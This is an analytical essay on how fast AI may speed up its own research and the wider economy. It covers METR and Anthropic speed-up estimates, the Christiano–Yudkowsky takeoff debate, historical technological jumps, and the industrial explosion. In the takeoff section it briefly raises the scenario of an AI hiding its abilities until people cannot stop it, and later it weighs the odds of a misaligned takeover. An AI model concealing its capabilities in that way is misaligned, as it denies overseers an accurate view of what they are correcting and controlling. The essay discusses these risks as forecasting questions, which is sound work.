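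People made the most fundamental improvements. One was Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's weights during training, which cut training time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it to train much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) count four recent records that entrants credited to AI systems in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Two typical AI contributions saved about 1 per cent each, one by replacing slow loops with faster library code and the other by merging two operations on the chip.

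METR then compared agents and people by cost, using what it calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

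METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. Spending $3,000 on human work buys an improvement of only about 1.2 per cent. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but then found few more. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, but cheaper experiments probably would not have raised the agents' final scores. The figures don't measure what people and agents can achieve together, which may be more than either would alone.

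Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but can't reach the high ones. If *s* is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach, then

improvements left = s × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − s) × e^(−hH)

*H* and *A* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *h* and *a* are how quickly each finds improvements. If agents can reach only 30 per cent of the improvements, they will not find the other 70 per cent however much is spent on them. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 agents could advance well-studied problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Running the agents twice would not double that gain, because they would already have found most of the easy improvements in the first run.

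The model helps to explain why agents did so much better in Anthropic's tests than in METR's. A 52-fold speed-up is possible on code that nobody has tried hard to improve, and two researchers working for a week leave many easy improvements to find. After people have worked on a problem for years, agents find far fewer. In the model, each new generation of AI therefore brings a one-off jump in progress, after which people continue at their old pace. In most models of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, better AI makes research permanently faster.

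The apple-picking model understates how useful AI can be because it leaves out that agents help people work faster and that each human discovery can bring new improvements within the agents' reach. New models also arrive so often that a series of jumps could look like steady acceleration. Self-improvement could still keep accelerating if each doubling of the agents' time horizon let them find enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. That depends on how many easy improvements remain, which nobody has counted outside small contests like this one.

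### The speed-up so far

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, whose central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

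The AI Futures Project derived a slightly lower figure, a 1.7-fold speed-up, from METR's own assessment. Kwa's calculation gives about the same figure by a different method. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation because both estimates rely on data from Anthropic. Kwa's figures also date from the spring, before the latest models.

The best single estimate is therefore that AI made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast in late 2026, though METR's stated uncertainty is consistent with values from about 1.2 to 2.5. Neither the fourfold estimate of output nor the eightfold rise in code is a credible measure of how much faster research has become.

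Evidence about other companies is thinner. OpenAI reports that the amount of text its models produce per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but this measures how much researchers use the models, not what they achieve with them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that nearly all such evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

People still decide which problems to use compute on, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. AI may be closer to learning to make these judgments than the agents' rejected papers suggest. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that human experts later criticised, but they listed the fatal ones among minor complaints, and the agents treated them all alike. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts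 to train better research agents. The experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad.

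## Whether ability rises smoothly or jumps

If AI gradually gets better at choosing research problems, companies will see mediocre research agents before excellent ones, and people can test safety methods on slightly weaker systems first. If the skill arrives suddenly, one model might need constant direction and the next almost none, so the safety methods would have to be ready beforehand.

### What counts as a jump

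AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond what the earlier trend predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, and large if it is 100 years or more.

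A takeoff can be very fast without any discontinuity. If a research AI improves by ten per cent every week, anyone who extends the trend will expect each gain. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is about as high as the points a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, as the essay describes it, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

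Measuring jumps in years of progress works less well for AI than for older technologies. A ten-year jump is a gain of about a third in a field that improves by 3 per cent a year, but a gain of ten billion times in one that improves tenfold every year. An AI model could therefore greatly surprise people and still be only a year or two ahead of the trend.

### Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, through many inventions over decades, each making others possible. He also expected the first human-level AI to be human brains copied into computers, which now looks unlikely. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, more compute and the AI's own work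 would make it superintelligent within hours or at most a few years.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff will probably be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of an AI is easier to build than the AI itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Many companies would have a reason to try, because even that version would be very valuable. The world should therefore already be changing fast by the time anyone has incredibly powerful AI. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

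A takeoff is slow by his test if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose output grows by 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 per cent in successive years. Output more than doubles between the start of the second year and the end of the fifth, and first doubles within one calendar year in the seventh. This takeoff counts as slow, although growth rises from an ordinary rate to an unprecedented one in six years. If growth went directly from 6 per cent to 200 per cent, the takeoff would be fast. After Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the matter in 2021, Metaculus users gave a 69 per cent chance that the four-year doubling would come first.

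Yudkowsky objects that economic output can lag far behind ability. Regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy for years, or an AI might pretend to be weaker than it is until people can no longer stop it.

Yudkowsky also doubts that ability will rise smoothly. Christiano's argument implies that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that the gap between the two could be a month or even an hour, and compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows exponentially.

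Crossing the threshold brings a sudden change in AI only if generations are very short or the gains soon become much larger. When each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last, their number doubles in 693 generations, which pass quickly. If a generation of AI took a month and improved on the last by the same 0.1 per cent, doubling would take 58 years.

### Chimpanzees and people

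Yudkowsky's best evidence for a jump is human evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and people have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI works the same way, many increases in scale might bring modest gains before one is transformative.

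Humans took about seven million years to evolve, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* admits that this comparison is very forced, but a year would be too short for chimpanzee-level AI to double the world economy before human-level AI arrived.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not engineering skill, so a simple change that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when it finally does. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find such gains early, while the gains are still small.

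Yudkowsky answers that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change in design can evidently produce a very wide range of abilities.

Christiano is more convincing in this exchange when companies know what they are looking for. If a small change makes a model better at coding, they will probably find it. His reply is weaker when progress depends on an idea nobody has had, because companies can't gradually improve a method that doesn't exist yet. Even then, the first version of a new method may work badly, which would make the start of the transition gradual.

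### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. It found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of the trends, and one equal to a hundred or more years in 15. In many cases, the trend before the jump was too unclear to make the jump convincing. Only ten events produced large jumps that clearly broke with the past. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them.

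| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
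| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about the speed of an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they were four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles developed in a similar way, and Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

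Nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on new basic science. Over a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight. The first atomic bombs were then more than two thousand times as powerful as the best earlier explosives. But nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so the jump was in power for weight rather than in overall value.

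Some of the other jumps were in features that few people had reason to maximise. The Paris Gun's designers gave up accuracy and payload for enough range to frighten a distant city, and the *Great Eastern* never filled its holds. Including less certain cases, product features such as a ship's size had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This fits Christiano's view that jumps are rarer in measures that people are trying hard to improve, though Grace leaves the question open.

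Jumps also tended to come with faster growth. Progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Large, clear jumps happened about once per thousand years in an average trend, and accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately checked 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Sempere guessed that about 4 of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought even 4 might be too many.

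The survey included only two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. This is weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly, because ten years is a high threshold in a fast-moving field. The image-recognition trend also had only two years of earlier data.

The *Great Eastern* shows how much the result depends on the curve. British warships had been growing along a curve with a mathematical singularity in the late 1860s. Because that curve was about to reach infinity, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it, even though it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

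### Emergent abilities

Researchers had a smaller version of this argument about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which were missing from small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

For example, suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50 per cent to 70, then 90, then 99, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 per cent to 3, then 35, then 90. A test that gave credit for each digit would show gradual improvement. Small tests also make improvement look more sudden than it is, because they miss the rare successes of weaker models.

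But for many tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A proof with one false step is invalid, so a steady fall in a model's error rate can lead to a sudden rise in the number of valid proofs it writes.

Smooth average progress can also hide sudden gains in individual skills. A comment quoted in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* suggests that a model's loss falls smoothly because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each with its own plateaus and breakthroughs. Later work supports part of this, since researchers can predict average performance over many tasks more easily than performance on any single one. So the 2023 reply showed that some sudden gains were artefacts, but not that every important ability develops gradually.

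### Mathematics as a test

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 and a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky thought success somewhat more likely.

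In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The result counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, but a bad forecast doesn't prove that ability jumped. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The medal therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

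OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, said that models had progressed steadily from problems that take top human solvers about 0.1 minutes to ones that take them 1, 10 and then 100 minutes.

Progress on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, looks more abrupt, though ability may have risen steadily. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index, a steady rise in ability would take the score from 5 per cent to 18 after three months, 48 after six, 79 after nine, 94 after twelve and 97.6 after fourteen. We would need the scores of the models in between to tell whether there was a jump.

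Benchmark scores also cannot rise above 100 per cent, a limit that does not apply to unsolved problems. On 20 May 2026, according to *An OpenAI Model Just Cracked an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model connected the problem to algebraic number theory, which specialists in that field had never applied to it.

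In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Each problem took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which the paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists work on subjects including matrix multiplication, scheduling and the colouring of the plane.

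Releasing all the model's successes on one date makes the change look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on only 9 per cent of them. If many open problems are about equally hard, a modest improvement can also bring hundreds within reach at once.

A rough calculation puts the Erdős result on AI Impacts' scale. Nobody knows how long the problem would have taken a person, but suppose it would have taken a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 1,200 times as long as a 100-minute Olympiad problem. If the time horizon in mathematics doubled every 3.5 months, as METR found for recent models on software tasks, an increase of that size would take about three years. OpenAI took ten months, so the result came about two years early. Even if the problem needed a century of work, the result would be only about four years early.

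By AI Impacts' definition, this was probably not even a moderate discontinuity. But some forecasters expect an entire takeoff to last two years, so a jump of that size could still upset people's plans.

OpenAI's own explanation is that a gradually improving model crossed a threshold. According to overfeed.news, the company said that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose pretraining loss was about 0.76. Loss had been falling unusually fast since early 2026, so the underlying trend was not entirely smooth either.

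A small change in loss can matter a great deal over a long piece of reasoning. When loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the typical probability the model gives the correct next fragment rises only from 45 to 47 per cent, but the correct text for a passage of 100 fragments becomes about 55 times as probable. This makes a threshold plausible, but doesn't show that it lies at 0.76. OpenAI identified that level only after seeing the results, and models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, depending on their later training.

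Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to the chart, which was that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get a warning from a smooth curve. We don't know what loss a model needs before it can choose good research problems, whereas everyone knew that a plane had to fly about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic.

The evidence from mathematics fits a steep trend crossing thresholds better than a single large jump in ability. Christiano was right that weaker versions would come first, since models won Olympiad medals before they solved hundreds of open problems. But the two were only 15 months apart, much closer to the pace Yudkowsky feared than to the decades Hanson expected. World output is still far from doubling in four years, so Christiano's test remains undecided.

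OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over five months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, or about three years at the earlier rate. "Transformative" is too vague to test, but if OpenAI named the capabilities in advance, outsiders could check whether loss predicts when they arrive.

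## Whether faster AI research would quickly change the wider world

An AI company could build models far beyond human ability while hospitals, factories and wages stayed much as they were. Most people who talk about the singularity mean a wider change, in which new medicines, machines and weapons arrive faster than anyone can follow. For that to happen, AI has to speed up research in other fields, and industry has to grow fast enough to build what the researchers invent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call the first a technology explosion and the second an industrial explosion.

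### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years, even if AI never accelerates its own development. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The ten years begin when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined, a point they think AI will probably reach within two decades.

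They start from how fast AI's contribution to research is growing. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million word fragments in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The number of chips available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort by 25 each year, while the number of human researchers grows by 4 per cent.

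To find out how much effort a century in a decade would take, they use Jones's model of innovation, with λ = 0.75 for crowding and β = 2.4 for ideas getting harder to find:

1. With 4 per cent more researchers each year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.
2. Making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times, as much research effort.
3. Keeping up that pace for ten years, as ideas get harder to find, takes 40 per cent more effort each year, or 29 times as much by the end.
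4. Research effort must therefore grow by a factor of 21.5 × 29, or about 620.

These values put returns to research at about 0.3 for technology as a whole, so progress would not keep accelerating by itself and would stay fast only while AI research effort kept growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the required increase up to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

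In their conservative case, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up software progress. Models still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the number of chips running them doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. The total increase passes 10,000-fold in under six years and reaches ten million-fold in ten. Under their model, this growth would produce more than 300 years of progress, before any allowance for experiments.

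The allowance for experiments is the weak step because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for too few laboratories. In a footnote, the paper tries a harsher assumption, that each tenfold rise in research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Progress is then 13 times as fast at the end of the decade but only about seven times as fast on average, which gives 70 years of progress in the decade instead of 100. This calculation still doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and the paper concedes that the case is no longer clear under the harsher assumption.

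### From software to chip factories

More chips would raise AI research effort further, and AI could help make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, gives rough estimates for three feedback loops. Its odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for improvement |
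|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print the chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but sales of NVIDIA's AI chips have doubled about once a year, so printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

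If a software explosion doesn't happen, adding better chips could still bring what they call an AI-technology explosion, and adding new factories as well could bring a full-stack explosion. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent if the software and chip loops run together, and 90 per cent if the factory loop runs too.

A software explosion could happen in one company's existing data centres, and could give that company or its government enormous power before much else had changed. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries, so it would be hard to miss. Forethought also describes an intermediate "bumpy" scenario, in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls and has to wait for hardware.

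### Robots that build robot factories

Factories need physical work as well as good designs. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to begin by directing human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones and receive constant advice. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving to manual jobs. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robot factories. Much later, machines built on the scale of molecules might copy themselves even faster.

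They estimate that robots would at first take about a year to double in number. The value American manufacturers add each year is about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might halve that time. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates about a year, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Both estimates apply to an economy that AI and robots can already run without people.

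Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as robots become cheaper to make. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the world starts with 100,000 humanoid robots. The first nine doublings take just over five years and produce about 50 million robots, still far fewer than the world's human workers. The next nine take eight months, if there is enough energy and material. An industrial explosion could therefore look unimpressive for years before it transformed the economy.

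Growth in robot production would also start slowly. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, so even if humanoid production doubled every year, it would take about five years to reach the limit.

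### Why adoption may set the pace

In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes society when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They expect profound effects, comparable to those of electricity, but think these will come gradually even if AI abilities keep improving quickly.

They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt. If each stage took five years, making the first one ten times as fast would shorten the whole path only from 20 years to 15.5. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the World Bank, point to a "big gap between models and products", because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

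Each stage has its own obstacles. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly any ChatGPT users had switched to them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss products such as self-driving cars, which improve by failing in real conditions. Developers have to wait for those failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

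Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would remove these obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. Their argument is convincing for anything that needs a regulator's permission or a customer's trust, but less so where one organisation controls every stage, as an AI company does when it uses its own models for research. Competition could also shorten the later stages. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if a single country waived slow permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

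### Weak links

Economists reach a similar conclusion by looking at how tasks depend on each other. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well make the economy grow faster, but only once it has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

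Suppose a firm makes a product in 20 tasks of one hour each, and AI learns to do ten of them in six minutes each. The product then takes 11 hours to make instead of 20, so the firm can make 1.8 times as much. If AI then becomes a hundred times as fast at those ten tasks, the product still takes just over 10 hours, and output rises by only another 10 per cent. An explosion in AI ability can therefore have little effect on output if AI gets better only at what it already does.

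Output rises much more when AI learns new tasks. In the next table, AI fully takes over one more task every two years, and workers move to the tasks that remain.

| Year | Tasks left for people | Output compared with the start | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.3 times | 3% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 times | 4% |
| 30 | 5 | 4 times | 7% |
| 38 | 1 | 20 times | 22% |

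Weak links delay the explosion in this example but don't prevent it, and most of the growth comes at the end. If AI took over a task every month, the whole table would cover 19 months. The multi-sector model that reached a singularity within six years also depends on AI continuing to take over new tasks quickly enough.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so an economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

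Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary enormously with the assumptions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a result in which AI makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, which adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) by the blogger Bayesian Investor. He expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will come earlier than they are willing to imagine. An economy growing at 13 per cent a year doubles in under six years, which is too slow for even the slow takeoff in Christiano's test. At 30 per cent, it doubles in less than three years.

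Weak links also undercut the case for a century's worth of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine, because overall progress is an average. But when an industry becomes far more productive, it often shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming has become hugely more productive, and it now makes up less than 1 per cent of American output. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this can happen. A century's worth of new mathematics might therefore barely show in national income.

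### The record in 2026

If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) checked public records for a change of pace since January. Reports of security flaws showed by far the clearest rise.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
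| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

In cURL, the number of flaws rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14, so the new reports aren't all trivial. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only about 1 per cent of Microsoft's reports mention AI, so AI's share of the rise at Microsoft is unknown. The effect on attacks has been smaller so far. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 45 per cent more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more flaws that attackers had used. Attacks can come months or years after a report, so the gap may close.

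METR found a likely but smaller acceleration in mathematics. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers on the preprint site arXiv in July, up from 377 in January, though a count of papers is a poor measure of their value. By August, AI had helped settle three questions from five well-known lists of open problems. METR considered this weak evidence, but OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems makes the acceleration much harder to doubt.

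METR followed seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and found no clear change in the rate of progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and shows no sign of speeding up. The commercial optimisation program Gurobi became 13 per cent faster in 2022 but only 0.6 per cent faster in 2025. METR finds this puzzling because several teams have reported AI systems that beat previous records. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, or people may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve algorithms. This matters because a software explosion depends on better algorithms.

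Science more broadly had changed little by the summer. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per arXiv paper. Output per author had risen since November 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

Economic growth hasn't visibly changed either. The published version of Jones's essay, *AI and Our Economic Future*, still describes American growth as having held steady at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) predicts that AI's effect on total growth will look modest for years, though AI might help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer.

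This record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose decade starts only when AI does as much research as people. Fields where AI has clearly sped up discovery will provide a better test. If new products and higher output follow within two or three years, adoption slows change less than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

AI may cause harm before it is widely adopted. Jones points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Automating a bank means improving nearly everything it does, whereas an attacker may need only one flaw in its software.

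## When it makes sense to leave long-term problems to future AI

If takeoff may come within years, someone working on a long-term problem has to decide whether to continue or leave it to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the most sweeping argument for leaving it, which is that people should now work only on alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend it to have, and leave everything else for later. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, the argument goes, it will take control and progress on other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems.

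Someone can accept this argument and still think that war and disease matter enormously, because it is only about who should work on them and when. But it assumes that superintelligence will arrive before the other problems do their damage, and that there are only two possible outcomes.

Even if there are only two, the argument doesn't show that other work is worthless. Suppose the chance of a misaligned takeover is 60 per cent. Work on other problems then matters only in the remaining 40 per cent of cases, so it loses 60 per cent of its value. That is a large reduction, but someone with a rare talent for preventing pandemics might still do more good working on that than on alignment.

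*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that it can be rational to delegate to an AI without fully trusting its values, if it does well enough on the problems that are likely to come up. Delegating also changes which problems come up, because a more capable agent gets into situations its user never would. Those situations may offer options good enough to make a slightly misaligned AI worth using, or problems bad enough that even a trustworthy one isn't.

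### Philosophy with a deadline

The idea of deferral goes back at least to the last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage headed "Philosophy with a deadline". It begins with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than we otherwise would have. If someone proves a theorem in 2030 that others would have proved in 2040, the world gains ten years of knowing it. Those years are worth a lot if people use the theorem at once, but little if nobody needs it before 2040.

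Bostrom suggested leaving some of the "eternal questions" to more capable successors, who might be machines or people with enhanced minds. In the meantime, researchers could work to ensure that such successors exist. He called this "deferred gratification". *Superintelligence 29*, from the reading group on his book, summarises it as working on time-sensitive problems instead of timeless ones.

Bostrom's claim is narrower than the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. He applied it to questions whose answers lose little value by coming late, and he says in a footnote that he didn't mean nobody should do pure mathematics, only that some of the best minds might want to switch. Events have supported him on mathematics, since OpenAI released AI results on 372 open problems in October 2026. Someone who put one of those problems aside in 2014 delayed the answer by at most twelve years, a small loss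 if the answer had no use in that time.

*Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), a blog post that largely agrees with Bostrom, points out an oddity in how he values work on a discovery, which is by how much sooner the discovery arrives. Two groups announced proofs of a famous conjecture on the same day. Suppose that without either of them, the proof would have taken another ten years. By Bostrom's measure, each group's work was worth nothing because the other had a proof too, yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years. If each group had left the problem to the other, the proof would have been delayed by ten years, and people who leave a problem to AI run a similar risk.

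A commenter on the post objects that nobody knows when a result will be needed. For example, Google's search engine originally relied on a theorem about a hundred years old. The theorem could have come fifty years later without harm, but not two hundred years later. The blogger replies that researchers have to set priorities despite such uncertainty. That is true, but even a "timeless" question may have a deadline that nobody knows about yet.

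Leaving problems to future AI can also become a reason to build it sooner. If people wait for superintelligence to solve ageing and disease, more people die with each year of delay. A later paper by Bostrom, as described in *Full speed ahead*, considers only the interests of people alive today. Its calculations tend to favour launching superintelligence early, and in some cases immediately, even if the chance of doom is 95 per cent. The risk would look far worse if the calculations counted future generations, as Bostrom's earlier work did.

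### Where waiting costs little

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept leaving problems to future AI in many cases, and give the search for new drugs as an example. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, extra money spent on searching by hand now helps only until that AI arrives. Suppose a team finds one promising drug a year, and in five years AI starts finding a hundred a year. The AI would match the team's five years of work in less than three weeks. Patients who fall ill during those five years still need the team, so the argument only counts against expanding the manual search.

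They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on technology that shapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late in a takeoff. They still want a few people to develop expertise in both areas.

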